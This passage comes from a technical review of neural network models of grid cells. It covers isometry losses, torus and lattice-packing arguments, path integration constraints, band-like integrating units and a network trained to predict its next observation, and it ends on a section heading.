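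An animal could partly judge distance from elapsed time. Its positions a fraction of a second apart must be close, so it could safely pull their codes together. But a long interval doesn't imply a long distance, since the animal may have come back, and the invariance loss depends on these returns. Time is even less useful in the simulated data, because the average step is about 11 cm and most successive positions already count as far apart.

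Recognising places by sight, smell or touch is a better candidate. If the current sensations match those stored from an earlier moment, the animal can treat the two moments as the same place, and if they differ clearly, as different places. This would require several things:

- The animal has to remember earlier grid codes together with the sensations that accompanied them, because the losses compare moments that can be far apart in time.
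- Sensations have to change enough within a few centimetres to mark a boundary between near and far, and they must not depend too much on which way the animal is facing.
- Distant places that look alike must be rare. Otherwise the invariance loss would pull their codes together when the separation loss ought to push them apart.
- Routes have to cross often. An animal can't repeat the same 60 steps in 130 different orders, although foraging in a small enclosure does bring it back to the same places many times.

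All the simulated routes also begin from the same code. An animal would have to restore that code each time it returned to its starting place, which again depends on recognising the place.

The network also needs a velocity input that gives each movement along axes fixed to the room. Wang and colleagues point out that an animal's senses more readily supply its speed and how far it has turned. To convert these into "10 cm north", the animal needs to know which way it is heading in the room, so it must have a sense of direction before this kind of training can start. The isometry loss needs little else, since it compares successive codes with the length of the step between them, and the capacity loss needs only a running average of the code. Only the separation and path invariance losses depend on a judgement about place, and without either of them the network lost its spatial tuning altogether.

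## Losses that make equal steps change the code equally

When Schaeffer and colleagues left out their isometry loss, their network still formed several modules, but the lattices looked more like squares. Earlier models from a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, relied mainly on isometry. The group argued that hexagonal lattices follow if equal steps change the code by equal amounts. Its experiments support a link between isometry and hexagonal lattices, but the mathematical argument has gaps, and most of the models also train on place-cell activity.

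### What local isometry requires

Under local isometry, a short step in any direction changes the code by s times the step's length. If a 5 cm step east changes the code by 0.10 and a 5 cm step north changes it by 0.20, the ratios of code change to distance are 2 and 4 per metre. An isometry loss pushes these ratios toward the same value.

Short steps of equal length change the code equally in all directions only if the changes produced by steps east and north are vectors of the same length and at right angles. The angle matters because a diagonal step combines the two changes. For example, if 5 cm steps east and north each produce a change of length 0.15, but the angle between these changes is 60°, a 5 cm step north-east changes the code by 0.18 and a 5 cm step north-west changes it by only 0.11. When both conditions hold, small shapes on the floor keep their angles in the code, which is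 why the property is also called conformal isometry.

The scale could still differ between places, for example 3 per metre in the middle of the room and 6 near the walls. Some of the losses below allow this because they compare only steps from the same place. The variance loss of Schaeffer and colleagues pools steps from the whole arena and penalises unevenness both within and between places.

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*, justified isometry by its effect on errors. Suppose every unit has independent noise of variance τ², and the animal estimates its position as the nearby place whose code is closest to the noisy one. The mean squared error in position is then 2τ²/s². With the uneven ratios above, a code error of 0.02 moves the estimate by 1 cm if it lies along the code's east-west direction, but by 0.5 cm if it lies along the north-south direction.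 Isometry makes the two shifts equal, and a larger s reduces both.

The drawback of a large s is that it usually shortens the period, because a code of fixed length can change only so much before it starts to return to earlier values. The error formula applies only near the true position, so it doesn't include the risk of choosing the wrong lattice point.

### From motion matrices to rescaled velocities

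The series began with Gao, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position*. They represented each position by a vector and each movement by a matrix:

g(x + Δx) = M(Δx) g(x).

The arena was a square of 40 × 40 bins, and training learned a separate vector for every bin along with the coefficients of the matrices. The vector was divided into blocks, which stood for modules, and each block had its own matrices. If a block's vectors have length 1, the isometry loss asks for

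g(x)·g(x + Δx) = 1 − α‖Δx‖².

Since the squared distance between such vectors is 2 minus twice their inner product, the code then changes by exactly √(2α) times the length of the step, so s = √(2α). This applies to all steps where α‖Δx‖² is at most 1.5. In the hexagonal solution that Gao and colleagues derived, the longest such step is about a third of the distance between neighbouring firing fields, so "local" covers fairly long steps.

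A single block of six units, trained only on the motion equation and this isometry loss, developed hexagonal patterns, and so did a block of 100 units. Because these runs had no place-cell target, they are the best evidence in the series that isometry and consistent movement alone can produce hexagonal patterns.

In the 2021 model, each heading θ has a matrix B(θ), and moving a distance r along that heading multiplies the code g(x) by exp(B(θ)r). Gao and colleagues made B(θ) antisymmetric, so movement rotates the code without changing its length. The isometry loss penalises the squared difference between ‖B(θ₁)g(x)‖ and ‖B(θ₂)g(x)‖, the rates at which the code changes along two headings from the same place. The loss does not fix s, and it constrains only infinitesimal steps.

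Xu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells*, moved to a more conventional recurrent network,

g(x + Δx) = ReLU(W g(x) + U Δx),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The recurrent weights W are now the same for every movement, and velocity is an ordinary input. The isometry loss takes two steps of equal length from the same place, squares their ratios of code change to distance, and penalises the squared difference. For the ratios of 2 and 4 above, the penalty is (4 − 16)² = 144. The steps could be up to 15 bins long, or 37.5 cm in an arena 1 m wide, for the module with the widest spacing, and were shorter for the others.

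In the 2023 model, Xu and colleagues replaced the loss with an operation inside the network. Let f(θ) be the rate at which the unmodified network would change the code in direction θ. Before each update, the network replaces the length r of the step by

r′ = s r / ‖f(θ)‖.

In the example, let s be 3 per metre, the average of the two ratios. The network then rescales the 5 cm step east to 7.5 cm and the 5 cm step north to 3.75 cm, so both change the code by 0.15. Xu and colleagues usually set s to the average of ‖f(θ)‖ over all directions, though hexagons also appeared when they made s a trainable parameter. They compared this rescaling to divisive normalisation, a common effect in the cortex in which the activity of a group of neurons scales down each neuron's response.

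### The argument from isometry to hexagons

The 2022 and 2023 papers set out a theoretical argument that isometry leads to hexagonal lattices. A simple family of codes is useful for testing it. Let each pair of units follow the cosine and sine of one plane wave, with amplitude a_j and wave vector k_j. Any movement rotates each pair by a fixed angle, so path integration is exact and the code has constant length. For short steps,

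‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖² ≈ Σ a_j² (k_j·Δx)².

The code is isometric when this sum is the same for all steps of equal length.

Movements commute, in that going east and then north leads to the same place as going north and then east, so the operations on the code must commute too. Firing rates are also bounded. By a theorem about continuous groups, a commuting group that is connected and compact (roughly, closed and bounded) has the shape of a torus. Xu and colleagues conclude that each module's codes lie on a two-dimensional torus and so repeat along two directions.

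However, bounded activity does not guarantee repetition. Five equally strong waves of the same frequency, with directions 36° apart, give a code that is bounded, isometric and consistent under movement but never repeats exactly. It winds around a torus of more than two dimensions. Xu and colleagues assume two dimensions for each module, arguing that otherwise the module could be split into smaller ones. But splitting these five waves into pairs would give modules that are not isometric.

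*The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025), from a different group, reaches the torus by another argument. If the surface of codes is flat, finite and without an edge, a theorem relating curvature to shape leaves only the torus and the Klein bottle. The Klein bottle does not preserve the difference between left and right, so only the torus remains. This argument also assumes that the surface closes up, which a finite room doesn't require. The paper presents this closure as a property of the code, not of the room.

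Xu and colleagues (2023) next argue that the two periods are equal. Moving through one full period takes the code around a closed loop, whose length is s times the period if s is the same everywhere. They say that both loops are circles of the same radius because all codes have the same length, which would make the periods equal. But circles on a sphere can have different radii, as circles of latitude do.

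A code of two waves shows the problem. One wave repeats every 40 cm from east to west, and the other repeats every 80 cm from north to south with twice the amplitude. The code is exactly isometric because the product of amplitude and frequency is the same for both waves. The code's length is also constant, and its lattice consists of 40 by 80 cm rectangles.

Even equal periods would leave many possibilities. Xu and colleagues write that a lattice with two equal periods must be square or hexagonal, but the angle between the periods can take other values, which gives a rhombic lattice. Isometry does not exclude these lattices. Take two equally strong waves whose wave vectors have the same length and are at an angle γ between 60° and 90°. Add a third wave whose vector is the difference between the first two, and give it a squared amplitude of

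cos γ / (1 − cos γ)

times theirs. The resulting code is isometric for every γ in this range. At 90° the third wave disappears and the lattice is square. At 60° all three waves are equally strong and the lattice is hexagonal. At 75° the third wave has 0.35 times the squared amplitude of the others and the lattice is rhombic. Isometry over very short steps therefore allows a continuous range of lattices from square to hexagonal.

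Gao and colleagues proved that three equally strong waves at 60° satisfy isometry, but they acknowledged in the supplement to *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* that they had not shown this to be the only solution. The two perpendicular waves of a square lattice also satisfy it, because a step in direction θ changes one wave in proportion to cos θ and the other in proportion to sin θ, and cos²θ + sin²θ is always 1.

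Xu and colleagues argue that a hexagonal code can fit place cells better than a square one. The code must reproduce Gaussian place-cell activity, which has little power above some frequency. A periodic code can use only frequencies that lie on a lattice, and it can fit the activity better if more of them are below that limit. In their argument, a hexagonal lattice has more usable frequencies below the limit than a square one.

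This is true if the shortest wave vectors of the two lattices have the same length. The hexagonal lattice then has about 15% more frequencies in a large region. But the previous step of the argument made the periods equal. The 2023 paper takes the wave vectors to have length 2π divided by the period in both lattices, but under the definition in its own appendix, the hexagonal lattice's wave vectors are 15% longer than that. With equal periods, the hexagonal lattice therefore has about 13% fewer frequencies below the limit.

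Fixing the scale s instead of the period can repair the comparison. If the waves within each code are equally strong, two perpendicular waves and three waves at 60° have the same s when their wave vectors have the same length. The packing step would still need a proof that better packing leads to a better fit when several modules work together, and Xu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had not been able to prove the step rigorously. Because the step depends on the place-cell target, proving it would not show that isometry alone is enough.

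An isometry loss also doesn't determine the firing patterns of individual units. Rotating all the code vectors together leaves every distance unchanged but mixes the activities of different units. Six units that each show the stripes of a single wave can form the same geometry as six units that each combine three waves into a lattice. The loss is the same for both, so something else in the training, such as limits on each unit's activity, has to favour lattices in single units.

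### Longer steps favour hexagons

The losses in 2018 and 2022 also covered longer steps, for which the square and hexagonal codes differ. With two equally strong perpendicular waves that each repeat every 40 cm, a 2 cm diagonal step changes the code by only 0.2% more than a 2 cm step along one of the waves. For 15 cm steps, the difference is 13%. With three equally strong waves at 60°, the largest difference between directions at 15 cm is 0.6%. A loss that compares steps of this length can therefore favor the hexagonal code.

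This fits a 2018 result in which blocks of four or five units learned square lattices and blocks of six or more learned hexagonal ones. Each wave needs two units, so four units can represent two waves and six can represent three. The network seems to learn square lattices only when a block has too few units for a third wave.

An isometry loss with a fixed scale also favours a particular range of frequencies. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* explains that a low-frequency wave barely changes over the distances the loss covers, while a high-frequency one makes the codes for nearby places too different. The difference-of-Gaussians target has a similar band-pass effect, and Xu and colleagues suspected such a connection in 2022. An isometry loss can therefore supply the preferred frequency that a Gaussian place-cell target lacks.

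Neither effect guarantees hexagons. *The Principle of Isomorphism* tested a network of 32 units whose codes had to lie on a torus by construction. The loss rewarded isometry over short distances and set the size of the torus, which the researchers measured from the average code. Hexagonal patterns appeared only at intermediate sizes. The patterns were closer to squares on a large torus and diffuse on a small one. The researchers concluded that a torus and an isometry loss together are not sufficient for hexagons, and left open what selects the hexagon.

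Step length also can't explain the 2021 results, because that loss compared only infinitesimal steps. The place-cell target probably had more influence there.

### Grid scores with isometry

Xu and colleagues trained their 2023 networks in an arena 1 m wide, divided into 40 × 40 bins. The linear network had 360 units and the nonlinear network had 192. They compared the average grid scores and the percentage of units scoring above 0.37 with those of earlier models. The table also includes their own results from 2022.

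| Model | Average grid score | Units above 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Banino and colleagues, 2018 | 0.18 | 25.2% |
| Sorscher and colleagues, 2019 | 0.48 | 56.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, 2021 | 0.90 | 73.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022, ReLU network | 0.77 | 72.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022, LSTM | 0.73 | 68.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2023, linear | 0.86 | 82.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2023, nonlinear | 0.87 | 87.6% |

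The models with isometry clearly produce more regular lattices than the two without it. But the comparison doesn't isolate isometry, because the models also differ in their place-cell targets, their architecture and whether the modeller divided the units into modules. The percentages also depend on smaller choices. An appendix to the 2023 paper gives 78.65% for a nonlinear network with the GELU activation function, against 87.6% in the main comparison.

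All of these networks could path integrate. The 2021 model, for example, had an average error of 1.9 cm over 500 steps in a 1 m arena. Its error stayed below 0.01 cm when the researchers regularly replaced the current code with the stored code of the best-matching place.

### What happened without isometry

Removing isometry from an otherwise identical network is a better test of its effect. This test gives different results for the first model than for the later ones.

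| Model | How the code fits place cells | Patterns without isometry |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Similarity between codes | Grid-like but less clear, with some stripes |
| 2021 | Separate read-out weights | No hexagonal lattices |
| 2022 | Separate read-out weights | Stripes |
| 2023 | Separate read-out weights | Stripes or other non-hexagonal patterns |

The middle column suggests an explanation. In the 2018 model with several blocks, Gao and colleagues required the inner product of any two complete codes, scaled to length 1, to follow a Gaussian function of distance:

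g(x)·g(y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²).

When x and y are close, the right-hand side is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²), which has the same form as the isometry condition with α = 1/(2σ²). Removing the isometry loss therefore left an isometry constraint on the whole code, though not on each block. This may be why some blocks developed stripes while others kept their lattices.

The later models fit the place cells through separate weights u(y):

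g(x)·u(y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²).

Here the weights can compensate for distortions in the code. If a northward step changes the code twice as much as an eastward one, suitable weights can still produce round place fields. Fitting the place-cell target therefore only weakly constrains distances between codes, so isometry has to come from the loss or from the rescaled velocity.

This explanation follows from the equations, but none of the papers tested it directly. One could do so by training the 2018 model with separate read-out weights and no isometry loss. If the explanation is right, the model's lattices should disappear.

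The division into blocks also affected the patterns. In another 2018 experiment, Gao and colleagues removed it, along with the formula that tied together the matrices for different movements. Grid-like patterns still appeared with the motion and isometry losses, though less clearly in large networks, but they vanished with the motion and place-cell losses. A unit in a small block can mix only a few waves, whereas a unit in one large block can mix all the waves needed to match the place-cell target.

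The same experiments show that the isometry loss must be combined with the motion equation to produce grid-like patterns. None appeared with only the isometry loss or only the place-cell loss. The motion loss alone also failed, because the network can satisfy it by keeping every code close to zero.

The hexagons did not depend much on several other ingredients. In 2021, Gao and colleagues still found hexagons when they allowed negative read-out weights, and also when they dropped the requirement that B(θ) be antisymmetric. In 2022, Xu and colleagues found them even with recurrent connections between modules, although the isometry loss still treated each module separately.

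### Positions and modules supplied in advance

Except in the single-block runs of 2018, the networks that produced these hexagonal lattices also fitted place cells at known positions, so the training supplied the distances between places. In the 2021 to 2023 models the target was a plain Gaussian with a width σ of 7 cm, without the inhibited surround that made the targets of Sorscher and colleagues unrealistic. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* describes this target as a difference of Gaussians, but the formulas in the models' own papers have no inhibited surround.

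All four models also use position by learning a table with one code for each of the 1,600 bins and training the network to move between the entries. Every place therefore has a single code from the start, whatever route leads there. Training still has to make the network's updates agree with the table, but the network doesn't have to learn when two routes end at the same place. A network without position labels would have to learn this before local isometry could be defined for its code, because the definition treats g(x) as a function of position.

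The modules are only partly a result of training, because the modeller decides how many blocks there are and which units belong to each. Gao and colleagues found that the network needed several blocks to develop lattices of several sizes, but training determines the sizes. In the 2021 model, which had 16 blocks, the lattice spacings clustered around a few values, with ratios of about 1.5 between neighbouring clusters. The 2023 networks had clusters centred at 0.47, 0.77 and 1.01, which gives ratios of 1.64 and 1.31, although the paper prints the first as 1.37. The losses do not set these ratios directly, and the researchers compared them with the ratios found in rodent grid modules.

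## What path integration adds to a distance-preserving code

Gao, Xu and their colleagues trained their networks on distances and movements together, so their results don't show which lattice properties come from each. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*. They trained a feedforward network to turn positions into codes that preserve short distances, without any movement, and a recurrent network to do the same while path integrating. Units in both networks developed hexagonal firing patterns, but path integration affected how the lattices of different units fit together.

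### Hexagons without movement

The feedforward network receives a position x and outputs a code g(x). Its activities are never negative, and every code has length 1. The loss is

L = α E[ exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) (‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖)² ] − (1 − α) E[ ‖g(x)‖₁ ],

where E is an average over positions and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term compares the distance between two places with the distance between their codes. The exponential gives a pair of places σ apart a weight of 0.61 and a pair 3σ apart a weight of 0.01, so in practice only short distances have to match.

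The second term contains the L1 norm, which for non-negative activities is their sum. Because the term has a minus sign, a larger sum gives a lower loss. A code of length 1 has a sum of 1 if one unit is active and 2 if four units are equally active, so the term favours codes that share activity among many units. Such codes overlap, so the effect is similar to that of Schaeffer and colleagues' capacity loss, which pulled all codes together. Pettersen and colleagues did not get hexagons when they replaced the L1 constraint with one based on the L2 norm (ordinary vector length), and there is still no good explanation for this.

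Gao and colleagues found no grid-like patterns in 2018 when they trained with an isometry loss alone. The capacity term may explain the difference.

This loss also has a band-pass effect. Suppose two units follow the cosine and sine of a single wave with wavelength λ and amplitude 0.7. The amplitude can't be much larger because the code has a fixed length. Two places a distance d apart along the wave have codes that are 1.4 |sin(πd/λ)| apart, while the loss's target code distance is d.

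| Wave repeats every | Code distance for places 0.5 apart | Code distance for places 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0 |

The slowest wave gives both pairs codes that are too similar. The fastest separates the closer pair far too much and gives the other pair identical codes, while the wave in between nearly matches both distances. Non-negative activity can then favour combinations of three such waves at 60°, as it did with difference-of-Gaussians targets.

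The best frequency falls as σ grows, so σ controls the spacing of the grid. If σ is much larger than the arena, every pair of places has a weight close to 1, and if there are enough units, the best code consists of place cells.

Chu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, tested whether the type of distance matters. They trained feedforward networks with 32 output units on a similar loss, using either straight-line distance or Manhattan distance (the sum of the east-west and north-south separations). Their loss replaced the L1 term with one that held the spread of the codes near a set value. Straight-line distance led to hexagonal patterns and Manhattan distance to stripes. Across ten matched pairs of networks, average grid scores were higher with straight-line distance (P = 0.012). The difference remained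 without the input layer that made the coordinates periodic (P = 0.0025).

This is good evidence that treating all directions alike helps select the hexagonal pattern. But in the main experiment, only 117 of the 320 units trained on straight-line distance had a well-defined grid score, and Chu and colleagues set no threshold for counting grid cells.

They also constructed ideal populations by hand. Two sets of perpendicular stripes matched Manhattan distance with an error of 0.08 and straight-line distance with an error of 0.22. But they added the code distances of the two sets, which builds the Manhattan rule into the test. With ordinary vector distance, two perpendicular waves preserve straight-line distance over short steps.

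### Lattices rotated by 30 degrees

In animals, grid cells in the same module share an orientation. In Pettersen and colleagues' feedforward network, the lattices fall loosely into two groups whose orientations differ by about 30°. Non-negative principal component analysis of difference-of-Gaussians place cells, which also involves no movement, produces the same two groups. Experimenters have not seen this pattern in animals.

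The loss does not require the units to share an orientation, and mixing orientations may lower the loss. With three waves 60° apart, the code distance for longer steps still depends slightly on direction, rising and falling six times in a full turn. Rotating the waves by 30° swaps the rises and falls, so two groups of units offset by 30° cancel much of each other's variation.

Mixed orientations also help tell places apart. An aligned module responds the same way at two places one lattice step apart, but cells with rotated lattices would usually respond differently. Alignment would therefore be a disadvantage if the only aim were to encode position efficiently.

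Adding path integration aligns the lattices. A small example shows why this makes the code easier to update. Suppose an animal walks along an east-west line, and three cells have lattices with a spacing of 40 cm:

- Cell A fires at 0, 40 and 80 cm.
- Cell B has the same lattice shifted 10 cm east, so it fires at 10, 50 and 90 cm.
- Cell R has a lattice rotated by 30°. Along this line its fields are 40√3 ≈ 69 cm apart, so it fires at 0, 69 and 139 cm.

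A 10 cm step east from any of A's fields takes the animal to one of B's fields, so a connection from A to B that operates during such steps is correct everywhere. No connection from A can do the same for R, because the right update depends on which field the animal started in, and A's activity is the same in all of them. For example, a 40 cm step east from A's first field takes R from active to silent, while the same step from A's second field takes R from silent to partly active. The network could update R from other cells with R's orientation, but it would then need a full set of shifted copies at each orientation, which amounts to two modules.

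### One matrix for each movement

Dorrell and colleagues turned this idea into a precise constraint by requiring, as in Gao and colleagues' 2018 model, that one matrix update the code correctly for each movement Δx, wherever the animal starts. The matrices must combine in the same way as the movements. For example, the matrices for 10 cm north and 10 cm south must cancel. With a suitable choice of coordinates, such matrices split into 2 × 2 blocks, each of which rotates a pair of numbers by an angle k·Δx, along with entries that leave a number unchanged. Each block corresponds to one plane wave with wave vector k, so the code must have the form

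g(x) = a₀ + Σ [ a_d sin(k_d·x) + b_d cos(k_d·x) ],

with fewer than N/2 waves for N neurons. Each wave takes up two dimensions of the code and the constant a₀ takes up one. A population of 64 neurons can therefore use at most 31 waves.

The derivation treats the floor as a small patch of a very large torus because the theorem behind the blocks applies to closed spaces. An infinite plane allows some other matrices, but Dorrell and colleagues suspect they would all require negative or unbounded firing rates.

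This constraint alone does not produce grids, because random mixtures of a few waves also satisfy it and their rate maps have no clear structure. Dorrell and colleagues also required non-negative activity, limited each neuron's average squared activity, and used a loss that separates places. Constant activity counts toward this limit but doesn't help separate places, so a good code adds only enough to keep activity non-negative.

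Combining waves reduces the amount needed. A single wave with a root-mean-square activity of 1 has a trough of −1.41. Adding a peak-aligned wave with twice the frequency and half the amplitude, then rescaling the sum to a root-mean-square activity of 1, raises the trough to −0.95. Adding waves at higher multiples of the original frequency raises it further. In two dimensions, this favours a lattice of wave vectors, which produces a lattice of firing fields.

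Every neuron needs a set of waves like this, but the whole population must share fewer than N/2. Shifting a firing pattern changes only the phases of its waves, while rotating it generally requires new waves. The population therefore needs the fewest waves when its neurons' patterns are shifted copies of one another. This explains the alignment that a distance loss does not account for.

Dorrell and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, use a packing argument for hexagons. The loss favours waves that vary slowly enough to give nearby places similar codes but fast enough to change within the area the animal visits. A hexagonal lattice fits more wave vectors into this frequency band than a square lattice whose shortest wave vectors have the same length. Dorrell and colleagues offer this argument as a heuristic supported by simulations. When they set the spatial resolution l to a tenth of the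 width of the visited area, 64 neurons no longer formed hexagonal lattices, but 100 neurons did.

### When several modules are better than one

The number of modules depends partly on how the loss measures separation. The simplest measure is the average squared distance between codes, known as a linear measure because it is a linear function of the similarity between codes. Dorrell and colleagues consider it a poor objective because it most rewards pushing apart codes that are already far apart. Their main loss uses the same saturating exponential as Schaeffer and colleagues' separation loss, with σ now denoting its neural scale.

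For example, one code might give two pairs of places squared distances of 0 and 2, while another gives both pairs a squared distance of 1. The linear measure is the same for both codes, but with σ = 0.4, the saturating loss totals 1.00 for the first code and 0.09 for the second.

A single module resembles the first code because it gives places one lattice step apart the same code. Two modules with different spacings resemble the second, because places that share a code in one module usually have different codes in the other.

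The spacings also shouldn't be in simple ratios. Waves that repeat every 40 and 60 cm repeat together every 120 cm. If the second wave repeats every 56.6 cm instead, a ratio of about √2, the two don't come within 3 cm of repeating together until about 2.8 m. But each neuron's activity can stay above zero only if its waves have simple ratios. Dorrell and colleagues call this conflict a "harmonic tussle". Modules resolve it because the ratios can be simple within each module without being simple between modules.

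A simulation with 64 neurons and σ = 0.2 produced three modules, while σ = 0.4 consistently produced one. Lowering σ increased the number of modules but made the lattices less hexagonal. A saturating loss therefore allows several modules but doesn't guarantee them, which is consistent with the single module that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they removed their capacity loss.

The same group later compared the best non-negative codes of fixed length under different requirements:

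| Neurons | Measure of separation | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Few | Saturating | Cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |
| More than the number of positions | Either | Place cells | Place cells |

The linear loss in this comparison has no short length scale, unlike Pettersen and colleagues' loss, so without path integration it produces place cells, while theirs produces hexagons.

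According to these results, grid cells are the best code only when neurons are scarce and the code must support path integration. Whether neurons are scarce depends on how much space the animal has to represent. One place cell for every 5 × 5 cm patch would require 400 cells per square metre. Rats are estimated to have tens of thousands of grid cells, and 10,000 cells at that density would cover 25 m². The scarcity argument therefore makes sense for a code that covers a large territory or many environments, but not for one that covers a single laboratory box.

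### Band-like units that do the integrating

Standard recurrent networks do not have a separate matrix for each movement, and several studies have found that their grid units do little of the path integration.

Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, trained Sorscher and colleagues' network of 4,096 recurrent units in three simulated environments, each with a different random arrangement of place cells. They kept its difference-of-softmaxes targets. They identified 604 units, mostly with striped firing patterns, whose joint activity lay on a torus in every environment. Only 56 of these were among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, compared with about 89 expected by chance.

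The researchers then silenced units by setting all their incoming weights to zero, and measured the position error after 20 steps. Silencing units with high grid scores increased the error about as much as silencing random units. Silencing the band-like units increased it much more. With 200 of them silenced, the torus had broken down and the network could barely path integrate.

This seems to conflict with Sorscher and colleagues' finding that removing the units with the highest grid scores made position estimates much worse. But they compared those units with the lowest-scoring ones, while Schøyen and colleagues compared them with a random selection, which would include some band-like units. Grid units could therefore matter more than the lowest-scoring units but less than the band-like ones. The training also differed, since Schøyen and colleagues used three environments.

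Schøyen and colleagues suggest that the grid units mainly help convert the network's state into place-cell activity. When the grid units were silenced, the resulting error stayed almost constant over time. If those units were performing the path integration, one would expect the error to grow with each step.

The place-cell targets can't fully explain the band-like units, because Pettersen and colleagues also found them in their recurrent network, which was trained to preserve distances. When they removed the velocity input from subsets of units, those with higher grid scores tended to contribute less to path integration. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a trained network that path integrates without grid cells.

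Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, give grid cells a larger role. By pruning connections between groups of units, they traced a pathway in which velocity first reaches the band cells, band and grid cells integrate it together, and grid cells output the location. In their circuit model, based on this pathway, each group of band cells forms a ring that tracks movement along one direction. For example, a 10 cm step north-east moves the activity on the eastward and northward rings by the equivalent of 7.1 cm each.

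Rings need fewer neurons than sheets. A ring of ten cells can divide one direction into ten positions, while a sheet with the same resolution in two directions needs 100 cells. In their 2026 paper, Chu and colleagues compared hand-built circuits that received noisy velocity input for 1,200 steps. A band-cell circuit with 225 neurons was about as accurate as a grid-cell circuit with 900.

However, the grid circuit was at a severe disadvantage because its neurons were divided among five modules with five sheets each, leaving only 9 neurons per sheet in the smallest version and 36 in the largest. The saving may matter much less in a brain with thousands of cells per module.

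Chu and colleagues predict that cutting self-motion signals to an animal's band cells would severely impair its navigation in the dark, while cutting those to its grid cells would have little effect. Existing recordings give some reason to doubt this, because connections estimated from spike timing match the pattern by which conjunctive cells shift activity across a grid module. Trained networks have not yet reproduced this mechanism.

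## A network that predicts its next observation and develops grid cells

All the networks described so far trained on positions, distances between positions, or both. Wang and colleagues' network, presented in May 2026, instead learns to predict its next observation from a partly masked observation and a motion signal. After training, some of its units resemble grid cells and others place cells. Balasubramanian (2026), whose group built the network, said in a talk that they chose this task because, to assist planning and navigation, the brain has to predict future states that depend on the animal's path, using noisy and partly hidden sensory input.

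Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024) had already produced model place cells in *Time Makes Space* by training a recurrent network to fill in masked observations while limiting its total activity. In 2026, Wang and colleagues first tried to combine this model with an existing model of grid cells, but the units that should have become grid cells developed several irregular peaks or stripes instead of triangular lattices. This fits the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that grids disappear when the place cells used as targets vary in the size and number of their fields, as place cells that emerge from training probably do.

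### A smooth world made from random noise

The simulated arena is a square 220 cm wide. At every point, the animal receives 1,024 numbers, one from each sensory channel. To make a channel, Wang and colleagues assign an independent random number to each point of the floor. They then smooth these numbers by replacing each with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. They repeat this 1.5σ² times, with σ in centimetres, which approximates a Gaussian blur of width σ. The averages leave out points behind a wall, so the smoothing doesn't mix sensations from different rooms. There are 256 channels at each of four widths: 6, 8, 10 and 12 cm.

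The result is a set of random landscapes in which nearby places look alike by construction. Away from the walls, the expected correlation between a channel's values at two points a distance d apart is

exp(−d²/4σ²).

| Distance between points | Channel smoothed over 6 cm | Channel smoothed over 12 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 12 cm | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 24 cm | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 48 cm | 0.00 | 0.02 |

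Up to about 40 cm, the similarity between two observations therefore depends on the distance between the places, in the same way for every direction. Places farther apart than that all look about equally different from each other. An animal's real sensations would be much less regular. They would also depend on which way the animal faces, whereas these observations depend only on its position.

The observations have no preferred spatial frequency. As with Gaussian place cells, the average power of a smoothed channel falls steadily as frequency increases, and summing the power over the four smoothing widths does not create a peak. The band-pass effect of a difference-of-Gaussians target therefore can't explain this network's grids, and something else in the model has to set their spacing.

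The animal moves in a smooth random walk at an average of 40 cm per second. Each time step lasts a twentieth of a second, so the animal typically moves 2 cm per step. The motion signal consists of the change in heading and the speed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It does not include the direction of travel in the room, but the network can infer this from how recent observations changed. A preliminary analysis did find units that resemble head-direction cells, along with others that respond near walls.

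At each step, Wang and colleagues mask each channel independently with 20% probability. They replace a masked value with the channel's average over the arena, because a zero would be an artificial cue that the value was missing. About 820 channels remain, more than enough to identify the animal's position. The training therefore never requires the network to track position from movement alone, as an animal must in complete darkness.

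### Two halves of a network

The network has 2,048 units. Half of them receive the observation and the motion signal, and the output layer computes the prediction from the same units. The other 1,024, which Wang and colleagues call the free population, connect only to other units in the network, so they can affect the prediction only through the half that receives input.

The activity follows the update rule that grid-cell models commonly use, with the constant offset b fixed at zero. Training minimises

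Σ ‖ô(t) − o(t+1)‖², summed over time steps,

where ô(t) is the output at time t and o(t+1) is the complete observation one step later.

Four other features of the design affect the results.

**Dale's law.** All of a neuron's outgoing connections are excitatory or all are inhibitory. Wang and colleagues enforce this by writing the connection from unit j to unit i as

W_ij = |M_ij| s_j,

where s_j is +1 for 80% of the units and −1 for the other 20%. Training changes M but not s, so a unit can strengthen or weaken its connections but cannot change their sign.

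**Noise that grows with activity.** After each update, every unit's state h becomes

max(0, h + √(σ_n h + ε) ξ),

where ξ is a random number from a standard normal distribution and ε is a small constant. With the default noise level of σ_n = 0.8, a state of 1 receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.9, and a state of 4 receives about 1.8. This imitates the spike counts of real neurons, whose variance grows roughly in proportion to their firing rate.

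After each training update, homeostatic scaling pulls the total strength of every unit's outgoing connections slightly back towards its initial value. If the total had doubled, one correction would reduce it by about 0.07%. Without this scaling, grid-like patterns formed during the first 50,000 updates but faded with longer training.

Earlier models usually moved the animal to a new place after each short training segment and reset the network's state. In the model of Sorscher and colleagues, a small additional network sets the new starting state. Wang and colleagues instead keep the animal on one continuous path and carry the network's state from one segment to the next, so they never have to tell the network where it is.

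### Many place-like units and a variable number of grid-like ones

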